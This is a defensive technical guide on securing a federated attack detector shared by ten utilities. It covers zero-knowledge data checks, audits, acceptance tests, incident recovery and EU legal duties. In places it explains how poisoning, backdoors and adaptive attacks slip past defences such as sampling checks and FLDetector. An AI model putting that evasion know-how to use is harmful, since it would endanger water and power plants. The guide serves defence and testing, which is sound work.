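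### Proving the check without showing the readings

An operator could let the coordinator run the check on its telemetry, but that would reveal what the federation is supposed to keep private. Nijsse and colleagues therefore built a zero-knowledge version:

1. The operator commits to a batch of 1,024 rows by sending a 32-byte fingerprint.
2. The coordinator replies with an unpredictable number that selects 32 of the rows.
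3. The operator proves that these rows belong to the committed batch and that at most one of them fails.
4. The coordinator checks the proof and excludes the operator from the round if it is invalid.

Making the 806-byte proof took 12 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory on an Apple computer with an M3 Pro chip, and checking it took 0.29 seconds. In a federation that uses masks, the coordinator should check the proof before the operators agree on the masks, because excluding a member afterwards requires the recovery procedure for dropouts.

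Sampling catches flagrant cases but does not enforce the 1% threshold. A batch of replayed attacks in which 23% of the rows failed was caught 99.8% of the time. If only 2% of the rows fail, however, the chance that the sample contains at most one of them is about

0.98^32 + 32 × 0.02 × 0.98^31 = 0.87

A batch with twice the permitted share of failures would therefore usually pass. The 78% result comes from checking every row, so the private version would probably restore less. The private version also rejects about 1.5% of honest batches, or about four wrongful exclusions for ten operators over 25 rounds.

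The private version still reveals a little about the plant, because the coordinator needs the coefficients of each invariant to check the proof. In the tank example, the coefficient is 5 / 20 = 0.25, and anyone who knows that readings are five seconds apart can work out the tank's floor area. But when a proof fails, the coordinator doesn't learn which pump or tank was responsible, so the plant's staff have to investigate.

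### Tying the update to the checked data

A compromised operator can commit to honest telemetry, pass the check, and then train on poisoned telemetry. Nothing in the design prevents this, and it is easier than adjusting false readings to fit the invariants. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge the gap. A zero-knowledge proof of the training itself would close it, but that still requires far too much computation. The invariant proof involves about 300,000 arithmetic conditions, while Nijsse and colleagues estimate that proving the training would involve billions.

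They also suggest random audits, in which the operator reveals its batch for selected rounds and an auditor repeats the training. If the auditor picks each operator with a 10% chance per round, an attacker who cheats in all 25 rounds escapes with probability 0.9^25, or 7%, but one who cheats in only three escapes 73% of the time. The auditor sees real telemetry, so it should be someone the operator already trusts with that data, such as its security contractor. The operator also has to save its random settings, or the repeated training will give a different update.

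Signed sensor data would show where the readings came from. A chip in or next to each sensor would add a time stamp and a digital signature to every reading, and an auditor or a trusted program could check that the signatures are valid and the sequence unbroken. An intruder in the plant's data archive could then not invent or reorder readings unnoticed, so signatures would catch the spliced data that the invariants miss.

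Signatures would not catch someone who tampers with the physical signal before the chip reads it, or who carries out a real attack at the plant and records the result. Much existing equipment cannot sign data, and the original version of Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, has no authentication. A plant could sign its data at the archive server instead, but an intruder who controls that server could sign false readings. A signature also does not show that the operator trained on the signed data.

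Trusted hardware could provide that link. Each plant would run a protected program like the one described earlier for the coordinator. It would read the batch, check every row against the invariants, train the model and sign the update. The coordinator would then know that the same data went through every step, without seeing any of it. Computing power should not be a problem for a detector this small. Simulating all ten operators for 25 rounds took 17 seconds on one computer, though without protected memory.

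However, as Nijsse and colleagues point out, trusted hardware attests to the computation but not to the data that goes into it. The hardware would also be at the site that may be compromised, where an intruder has more time and access to attack the chip. If an attack like Foreshadow extracted the keys from one plant's processor, the intruder could sign any update in that plant's name.

A plant would need both technologies for an unbroken chain from sensor to update, and there appears to be no published example of a utility federation with such a chain. If a federation can afford only one technology, trusted hardware with an invariant check is the better choice, because an attacker can get around signed readings by training on other data. Plants can then add signing as they replace old controllers. Until a federation has either, random audits are the most practical way to make an operator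 train on the data it submitted for checking.

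## Testing the federation before it is used

Protections that work separately can interfere with one another. For example, noise added for privacy can hide a poisoned update. Members should therefore test the complete federation, with its real training settings and every protection switched on, before anyone relies on the shared model. The table sets out a test for a federation that trains an attack detector. The test measures the gain first because a federation that offers none needs no further testing.

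| Test | Measure | Pass mark | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over training alone | Increase in the share of attacks caught, for each operator | Lower 95% limit above the operator's break-even gain | The average rises while one operator's detector gets worse |
| Reconstruction audit | Improvement over an outsider's guess, for each confidential fact | No clear improvement, using an attack that works on an easy case | The attack places a pump threshold within 2 centimetres |
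| Membership test | Share of training days identified at a 5% false-alarm rate | Less than 10% | The attack picks out one training day in three |
| Poisoning by one operator | Targeted recall at every plant | Above the local detector's, whichever operator attacks | Accuracy holds steady while the detector misses one kind of attack |
| Poisoning by several operators | The same | The same, with as many attackers as the threat model allows | A rule that stops one attacker fails against two |
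| Outage | Targeted recall at every plant, and whether rounds stop when they should | Above the local detector's with the most absences allowed; no result with one more | The detector forgets what the missing operator knew |

### The gain for each operator

Each operator repeats its comparison with local training, this time with every protection switched on. The break-even gain in the earlier cost example was 20 percentage points. Suppose that five training runs with different random seeds give gains of 26, 31, 24, 35 and 29 points. The average is 29 and the standard deviation is 4.3, so the lower 95% limit is

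29 − 2.13 × 4.3 / √5 = 24.9

where 2.13 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the small number of runs. The operator passes, but this limit covers only the variation between training runs. If the test records contain just four attacks, catching one more adds 25 points, so the whole gain could rest on a single incident.

The test should include kinds of attack that are missing from the operator's own training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four network intrusion detectors and set each to a false-alarm rate of 1%. All four caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families in their training data. When Zaro left a family out of training and tested on it, average detection fell to 76% for the best detector and 23% for the worst. The detectors still caught at least 90.9% of altered copies of known attacks, so testing with those copies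 did not reveal the weakness.

The test records should also be later than the training records. Zaro's main experiment split traffic at random, so parts of one attack session could appear in both sets. With a split by time, one detector's score on known attacks fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%. At the higher rate, a plant detector that makes a decision every five seconds would raise 276 false alarms a day instead of 173. Either number would overwhelm a control room, so a plant should test at a much lower false-alarm rate or group neighbouring alarms together.

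### Leakage tests

The reconstruction audit described earlier should use whatever the coordinator will actually see. With secure aggregation, that is the smallest total the protocol allows.

A clean result means little if the attack was weak. Valadi and colleagues give an example involving normalisation layers, which keep a running average of the data. By default, the average that an operator sends back is 90% the coordinator's old value and 10% the value for the operator's own batch. If the old value was 2.0 and the new one is 2.1, the coordinator can calculate the batch's value exactly:

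(2.1 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 3.0

Earlier attacks used the blended 2.1 as their guide. An audit that does the same could pass a model that the stronger attack would break.

For the membership test, an operator can leave 200 randomly chosen days out of training and compare them with 200 days that it used. Random days are better than the latest ones because the attack might separate the latest days from the training days by season alone. The tester adjusts the attack until it wrongly flags ten of the unused days, or 5%, as training days. A useless attack would then flag about ten of the training days as well. If the days are independent, the chance of it flagging at least 20 is below 5%, which is why the pass mark is 10%. An operator that needs to hide longer events should test whole weeks instead, but will have fewer of them.

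### Poisoning trials

The pass mark for a poisoning test is the detection rate a utility would get without joining the federation. Suppose a utility's local detector catches 50% of attacks that slowly drain a reservoir, and the shared detector catches 80%. If a compromised member can reduce the shared detector's rate to 60%, the utility is still better off in the federation, but at 40% it would have been safer alone.

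Testers should give each operator the attacker's role in turn, since the member with the most examples of an attack can do the most damage. They should try corrupted telemetry, a backdoor and altered updates, then an attack designed to get past the federation's rule and checks. The open-source benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers more than 32 attacks and defences, which saves some programming. In the trial with several attackers, testers can start with the number in the threat model and add more until the detector fails, so that members know how many more attackers than expected the federation can tolerate.

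Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how stable an attack's effect is from round to round and how much it harms ordinary performance, rather than relying only on its success in the final round. An attack that works in only one round out of five is still dangerous if members install that round's model, so testers should record targeted recall in every round.

### Outage trials

Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, disconnected real devices from a federation that was learning to classify photographs. They ran separate trials with ten Raspberry Pi computers and seven Nvidia Jetson boards as clients. Training lasted ten rounds. They cut off 20% of the Raspberry Pis in round five and increased this to 80% by round eight. They cut off at most 60% of the Jetson boards, reaching that level in round seven.

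| Devices and data | Final accuracy, no outage | Final accuracy, with outage | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi, even data | 57.0% | 49.8% | 7.2 |
| Raspberry Pi, uneven data | 55.4% | 39.6% | 15.8 |
| Jetson, even data | 73.4% | 71.1% | 2.3 |
| Jetson, uneven data | 76.3% | 68.4% | 7.9 |

On both kinds of device, the loss was more than twice as large when the data was uneven. Sabo and colleagues attribute the Jetsons' smaller losses partly to their greater computing power. But a faster processor does not change the result of a fixed number of training steps, so the milder outage and smaller number of clients in the Jetson tests could also explain the difference.

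Another run left out the two Raspberry Pis that held most of the examples of two kinds of object. Overall accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and the model took seven rounds instead of four to reach about 50%. Accuracy probably fell further on those two kinds of object. A federation of utilities should likewise test its model without its most unusual members, as well as without a random few.

The outage trial should also check the privacy software. If the protocol requires seven of ten members, testers should disconnect four and confirm that the other six do not reveal a total. They should also shut down the coordinator and check that every installed detector still raises alarms.

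### Why published results look too good

Published results may not be a reliable substitute for these tests. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and found that common shortcuts made many defences look stronger than they were. It then repeated experiments on three defences to measure the effect.

About half of the papers divided their data evenly among clients, which makes malicious updates easier to spot. When the split is uneven, the method used to create it also affects the results. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on clothing images with 20% of clients malicious. Accuracy under attack was 75% with a common method that creates groups of clients with nearly identical data, at its most uneven setting. It was 59% with another method, which varies both the amount and the mix of each client's data. Without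 an attack, the two methods scored 84% and 86%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

Artificial slices also share equipment and recording errors, as in the water study. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* recommends testing mainly on data from separate sources, such as different hospitals, and using artificial splits to study particular effects. *A Crowdsensing Intrusion Detection Dataset For Decentralized Federated Learning Models* (2025) provides such data for small connected devices. It contains 288 hours of recordings from eight Raspberry Pis, in normal operation and while running eight kinds of malware. But the devices all ran the same sensor software, so they probably differ much less than eight water plants would.

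A weak defence can look strong when it is tested on an easy task. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. With the trimmed mean as the defence and 20% of clients malicious, the attack lowered accuracy by less than one point on MNIST but by as much as 50 points on a set of colour photographs.

About 40% of the papers used simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. Khan and colleagues show how misleading such tests can be, using FLDetector as an example. This defence predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too much. It caught every attacker in simple tests on images of digits and clothing. The researchers then designed an attack that stayed close to FLDetector's predictions. With FedAvg, the defence missed every attacker on three of four image datasets and at least two-thirds of them on the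 fourth.

Testing shortcuts can also overstate the damage an attack would do. In one digit-recognition experiment, an attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81% when clients used FedSGD for 2,000 rounds. With FedAvg, accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%, because training took just 50 rounds and gave the attacker less time. Operators therefore need results for their own training settings.

### Flawed datasets and misleading averages

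Many intrusion detection studies, including the label-flipping experiment by Muallem and colleagues, use CICIDS2017. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, traced its records back to the original network traffic and found serious errors. The software that prepared the data often closed a connection too early and recorded its last few packets as a separate connection. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. The labels were based on addresses and times, so many connections were labelled as attacks even though the attacker had sent no data.

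Because of these errors, the detector learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. About two-thirds of the supposed botnet connections were failed attempts to reach the attacker's server. The detector caught only 45% of the botnet records in the original data, compared with 99% after Engelen and colleagues corrected the dataset. For cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in web pages, detection rose from 11% to 67%, though the corrected dataset had only 27 examples of it.

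Overall accuracy was 99% both before and after the corrections, so a score of 99.9% on CICIDS2017 says little about rare attacks.

Switching to another public dataset may not solve the problem. Engelen and colleagues found similar errors in the 2018 successor. Flood, Engelen and colleagues examined seven widely cited datasets by hand and found design flaws (*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, 2024). Before using public data in an acceptance test, an operator should look for a corrected version and check a sample of the attack records against the original traffic.

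Overall accuracy can make a damaged model look more robust. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of ten categories. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, compared with 43% when the categories were balanced. But its average accuracy across the ten categories was only 27%, because it did well mainly on the category with the most images. Averages over clients can also hide poor results. In another test, an attack lowered the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most individual clients scored below 66%. Only 4% of the papers in the review reported results for individual clients.

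### A poisoning trial on real devices

*Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Huang, Otal and Canbaz, 2024) tested a federated intrusion detector on small computers, with a Raspberry Pi 4 as the coordinator and three, four or five Jetson Nano boards as the clients. The clients held unequal shares of 7,326 records of traffic using DNP3, a common industrial control protocol. A small neural network sorted the traffic into 11 categories, including normal traffic and several attacks. The clients trained for 20 rounds, and the coordinator used plain federated averaging with no defence.

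The researchers poisoned one client's data by giving random wrong labels to 70% of its records in six of the 11 categories. If all clients held equal shares of those categories, about 23% of the labels in them would be wrong with three clients, and 14% with five.

The shared model's accuracy settled at about 70% without poisoning. It settled slightly lower with poisoning, but Huang and colleagues give no exact figures in the text. The poisoned client did much worse than the others. The honest clients were less affected in a federation of four or five clients than in one of three, which fits the earlier finding that correct labels can outweigh false ones.

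This is weak evidence that a federation can tolerate poisoning. An accuracy of 70% on about 2,200 test records has a margin of error of about two points, so a slight drop could be chance. The attacker scattered its false labels instead of using them to hide one kind of attack, and the study does not report targeted recall. Although the abstract mentions model poisoning, the results cover only false labels. The dataset was also prepared with the same software that caused the errors in CICIDS2017, and Huang and colleagues do not mention checking for them.

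The hardware probably made little difference to these results. In *Demo*, Feng, Huber and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on four small physical devices and on four virtual ones inside a single computer. Both setups scored 82 out of 100 for digits and 81 for clothing. The physical devices took much longer and used about 33% of their memory, compared with 7% for the virtual ones. They also let the researchers measure power use, which was 3 to 3.5 watts per device.

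Operators can run poisoning trials in simulation, where many repetitions are practical. They need real hardware to run the outage trial and to check whether training and encryption finish on time on the computers each plant will use.

### What a small trial can prove

In the water study, the physical check wrongly rejected none of 25 honest batches. If the true rejection rate is p and the batches are independent, the chance of seeing no rejections is (1 − p)^25. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

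(1 − p)^25 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113

This is the 11% limit given earlier. At that rate, ten operators would face about 28 wrongful exclusions over 25 rounds. If one of the 25 honest batches had been rejected, the limit would have been about 18%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the federation would need to test 299 independent honest batches with no rejections.

Batches from the same plant are rarely independent. Suppose the 25 batches come from five plants, and all the batches from any one plant either pass or fail together. The trial then has only five independent results, and the limit rises to

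1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

or 45%. Adding more plants would therefore tell the members more than adding more batches from the same ones.

The same calculation applies to attacks. A defence that stops all ten attacks in a trial could still fail against up to 26% of attacks of that kind. That limit assumes the ten are a random sample of the attacks the federation will face, but a real attacker would look for one that works.

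## Running the federation and responding to a compromise

A detector that passed its acceptance tests can become unsafe if an intruder gets into one member's network. The ten utilities therefore need controls that make a break-in harder and records that let them undo its effects.

### Controls for every round

Each utility should identify itself to the coordinator with its own digital certificate and sign every update, along with the round number and the fingerprint of the model it trained on. Without those two details, an intruder could record a valid update and send it again in a later round. The coordinator signs each model it sends out, but a plant's software should also require a second signature from a member before installing a new release, so that an intruder at the coordinator cannot publish a release alone. Signatures prove who sent a file but not that it is safe, since a hijacked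 utility's poisoned update will also have a valid signature.

The training machine should be separate from the systems that control the plant. CISA recommends pushing data out of the control network through one-way links, so that the AI system has no permanent way in. A federation also sends models back, which a one-way link would block. The simplest solution is to run the detector outside the control network too, using the exported telemetry, and show its alarms on a screen in the control room.

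New versions should reach the plants in stages. Suppose the utilities train one round a week and release a detector every ten rounds. Each release runs at one plant for two weeks, alongside the old detector, before the other plants install it. This trial would expose a detector that raises far too many alarms, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appears during those two weeks.

Every plant keeps its local detector as a fallback, along with ordinary alarms such as a fixed limit on a tank's level. CISA advises operators to decide in advance when they will return to systems that don't use AI. The local detector can't replace those systems, because an intruder may have corrupted the telemetry it learned from.

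People should make every decision to act on the plant, so the detector should not have permission to send commands to pumps or valves. Staff should check an alarm against another instrument before they stop anything. If alarms shut down pumps automatically, an attacker could cut off the water by setting off the detector. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand, so they need to keep practising.

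### What to store

Recovery depends on records that the members made before anyone suspected a problem.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The shared model after every round, with its fingerprint | The coordinator, and at least one member offline | Returning to a clean version |
| Participants, weights, settings and the combined update for each round | The coordinator | Repeating a round and checking the result |
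| Each update, the random settings behind it and a fingerprint of the training data | The operator that produced it | Tracing a bad update |
| Targeted recall for each round | Every operator | Estimating when poisoning began |
| Which version each plant runs, including locally retrained copies | Every operator | Finding every affected detector |

For a model with a million parameters, stored at four bytes each, the shared models from 40 rounds take up 160 megabytes. Ten utilities' updates over the same period take up 1.6 gigabytes. These files are small enough to store easily, but a central archive of readable updates would be a target for anyone who can reconstruct telemetry from them, so each operator should keep its own updates on site.

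### A compromise found in round 40

In round 40, security staff at one of the ten utilities, utility J, find an intruder on its training machine. The login records show that the intruder arrived just before round 25. Most plants are running the detector released after round 30, which includes six rounds of suspect updates. The members respond as follows:

1. The coordinator stops training and cancels J's certificate. J disconnects the machine but does not wipe it, because investigators will need the evidence. Members that share a contractor or supplier with J check their own machines.
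2. Every plant stops using the round 30 release and returns to the round 20 release or its local detector. This comes before any retraining, because the plants are exposed now. Staff also find models that somebody retrained from the bad release, copies held by contractors, and backups that could reinstall it.
3. The members check whether poisoning could have begun earlier. The first recorded login is not proof, since the intruder may have deleted older records or corrupted J's telemetry archive before reaching the training machine. A fall in targeted recall before round 25 would be a warning sign.
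4. The coordinator restores the model from the end of round 24, and the members compare its fingerprint with the one they saved at the time.
5. The other nine utilities repeat rounds 25 to 40 without J, run the acceptance tests again and release the result in stages.
6. Each plant runs the clean detector over the telemetry recorded since it installed the bad release. The intruder may already have used the blind spot.

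In Rajabi and Toorani's simulation with ten clients, a round with secure aggregation took about 98 seconds. At that rate, repeating 16 rounds would take about 26 minutes. If the members doubt the starting date, they can return to round 14 instead and repeat 26 rounds in about 43 minutes. Testing and approving the new detector will probably take far longer than training it.

Repeating rounds also weakens privacy. All ten utilities trained the round 24 model the first time and nine train it the second time, so subtracting one total from the other can reveal J's update. Using newer telemetry and different random batches makes the result less exact. Software that prevents a different group from training the same model will block the repeated round unless the members have agreed on an exception.

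If the federation uses differential privacy, the abandoned rounds still count toward the privacy loss, because people have already seen their results. With σ = 5 in the earlier formula, the upper limit on the chance of detecting one protected unit rises from about 14% after 40 rounds to about 20% after 56.

The new detector may also be worse at recognising attacks if J held most of the examples of them. J can rejoin once it has new keys, a rebuilt machine and telemetry it can show is clean.

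### Tracing a hidden update

Responding is harder if nobody finds an intruder and the members notice only that targeted recall has collapsed. A coordinator that can read individual updates can recalculate the model without each utility in turn and see whose removal restores the detector. Secure aggregation rules this out because the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates, which was 67 for A, B and C in the earlier masking example.

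If the operators kept their updates, B and C can send theirs again under new masks. Their total is 55, so A must have sent 67 − 55 = 12. This exposes A's update even if A is innocent, and repeating the test for every suspect exposes all of their updates. A dishonest member can also shift the blame. If B reports 20 instead of 30, the new total is 45 and A appears to have sent 22.

Commitments like those in RoFL would prevent an operator from lying about which update it sent. Each operator would send a commitment to its update in every round, and could not later produce a different update that matched it. A trusted auditor could then examine the saved updates without giving them to the coordinator. Federations have to build this in from the start, because they cannot add commitments to past rounds.

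### What unlearning can and cannot remove

*Federated unlearning* tries to remove one participant's influence from a trained model without repeating all the training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, propose a method called FAUN. The coordinator averages each detected attacker's last ten updates. It then uses a small clean dataset to adjust that average to be as harmful as possible, and subtracts the result from the shared model. It repeats the adjustment and subtraction for ten rounds while the honest participants keep training, then runs 40 rounds of ordinary training.

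The team simulated federations with backdoors and measured how often the trigger still worked. In the main test, six of 20 participants were malicious.

| Task | Before recovery | After FAUN | After full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Small photographs | 88.2% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| News articles | 44.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

FAUN took 124 seconds on the digits, and full retraining took 406. Another unlearning method, FedRecover, took 744 seconds, so unlearning is not always faster than retraining. Retraining also ran for 200 rounds and FAUN for 50, and the comparison does not report how well the retrained model already performed after 50.

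FAUN would not help much in the round 40 case. The utilities have a clean model from round 24 and need to rerun only 16 rounds, fewer than the 50 FAUN needs. The method is more useful when poisoning began near the start or when nobody kept the old models. It needs a correct list of attackers and their individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The published formula appears to push the model further in the attackers' direction instead of back, so anyone who implements it should check the signs.

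*FedUP* (2025) instead sets selected model weights to zero. It chooses large weights on which the latest honest and malicious updates differ most. It does not need the attackers' cooperation, but it too has to distinguish their updates from honest ones.

Neither method can guarantee that nothing remains. After FAUN, a membership test on the attackers' data was right 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a test with that average can still identify a few records with certainty. Unlearning also changes only the copy of the model it is applied to. The intruder at J received the shared model in every round and can still study those copies for information about the other nine plants or use them to practise evading the detector.

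### What officials advise

The main government advice on securing training data is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published with five other agencies in May 2025. Its one short passage on federated learning recommends secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation. The document does not explain how to deal with a member that sends poisoned updates, or mention that hiding updates makes them harder to trace.

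Much of the general advice still applies. The agencies recommend signing datasets and every revision, and recording changes in a log that allows additions but no deletions. If the training database fails its certificate check, operators should stop the training run and audit the data. The agencies also say that an AI system's output should generally have the same security classification as its input. By that reasoning, a utility should protect its updates and the shared model as carefully as its telemetry.

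A slow fall in targeted recall deserves an investigation even if the plant's ageing equipment could explain it, because a patient attacker can move the model a little each round, as shown earlier. NSA suggests that slow changes in performance probably come from drift (gradual changes in the data) and that abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. A federation that relies on this advice could mistake a slow attack for drift.

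In December 2025, CISA and its partners published principles for AI in industrial control. They do not discuss federated training, but they warn that readings a plant might otherwise keep only briefly, such as pressures and flow rates, may remain accessible in a model trained on them. They also tell operators to add AI failures to their incident plans and maintain a known good state to restore. For a federation, that state includes the clean model from before an attack.

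### When an update is personal data

European data protection law covers information about identifiable people. Household meter readings and patient records clearly qualify, while a tank's level usually doesn't. It is harder to say whether updates and models trained on personal data also qualify.

According to the European Union briefing, the organisation responsible for the data has to decide case by case whether anyone could extract information about a person from the updates, and separately from the finished model. Training on site is itself processing, so it needs a legal basis even if no update leaves the site. The briefing is technical guidance, not an official policy position. It refers readers to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, under which a model is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is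 insignificant.

The leakage tests described earlier can inform that decision. A forecasting model that lets an attacker identify most of the customers in its training data would be hard to call anonymous. If updates are personal data, the members must also justify how long they store them for recovery and define the coordinator's legal role.

### Security duties under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers many operators in energy, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure. It requires them to manage supplier risks, handle incidents and keep services running, and makes their management responsible for overseeing this. It has no special rules for federated learning, but a utility would normally have to assess the security of the coordinator and the software provider as it does for its other suppliers.

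As adopted, the directive requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. National laws fill in the details. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to others. A poisoned detector might qualify even before anyone exploits it. J could therefore face a reporting deadline once it discovers the poisoning, as could each of the other nine once J warns them.

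### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets stricter requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These requirements will apply to infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027 instead of the original date of 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

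McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft official guidelines, gives three conditions for an infrastructure system to be high-risk. The system must be a safety component, it must help run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, and its user must be an officially designated "critical entity". The same detector could therefore be high-risk at only three of the ten utilities.

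Draft examples from the European Commission show how much depends on purpose:

| Use | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water supply | Yes |
| Finding anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Finding anomalies in grid data to improve future operation | No |
| Warning of possible outages, as one precaution among several | No |
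| Monitoring grid communication networks solely for cyberattacks | No |
| Forecasting electricity demand, with safety handled separately | No |

A detector that reads tank levels to find intruders falls between these examples. It serves cybersecurity, but it may also be how staff learn that a reservoir is draining. Under the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the decision depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Members should write down the detector's purpose and make sure plants use it that way.

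Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate. In the article, "model poisoning" means tampering with pre-trained components, not with a member's update. A federation should defend against both kinds of tampering, since altered updates also threaten the required robustness and cybersecurity.

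There is no official method yet for proving compliance. According to the European Parliament briefing, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Routine training rounds probably do not count as a significant design change, but a new model structure might.

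### What to put in the contract

Liability should depend on whether a member followed the agreed controls. A member that shared its signing key or concealed a break-in should pay for the damage, but one that did everything required and still suffered an intrusion should not face unlimited claims, because that would give members a reason to hide incidents. In the earlier cost example, a successful poisoning had an expected cost of $800,000 for one utility, or $7.2 million for nine similar ones. A small member could not pay that, so the contract needs a cap and probably insurance.

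The exit terms should let any member disconnect immediately during an incident without penalty. They should also state which models a former member may keep, when the coordinator deletes that member's records, and who pays for restarting training if the member wants its past contribution removed.

Audit rights should cover the coordinator's records and the software supplier as well as the members. A suspected member should have to show its saved updates and training data to an auditor that all members approved in advance. CISA advises operators to require that suppliers list their software components, report any finding that the AI gives improper advice, and let operators control whether AI features are turned off. Under the draft AI Act guidelines, a utility can also require a supplier to meet the rules for high-risk systems without disclosing its own status as a critical entity.

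Finally, the contract should require members to report a suspected compromise within hours, and it should name a person who can stop training and withdraw a release without a vote. If ten utilities have to meet first, the plants may keep running a poisoned detector for days.
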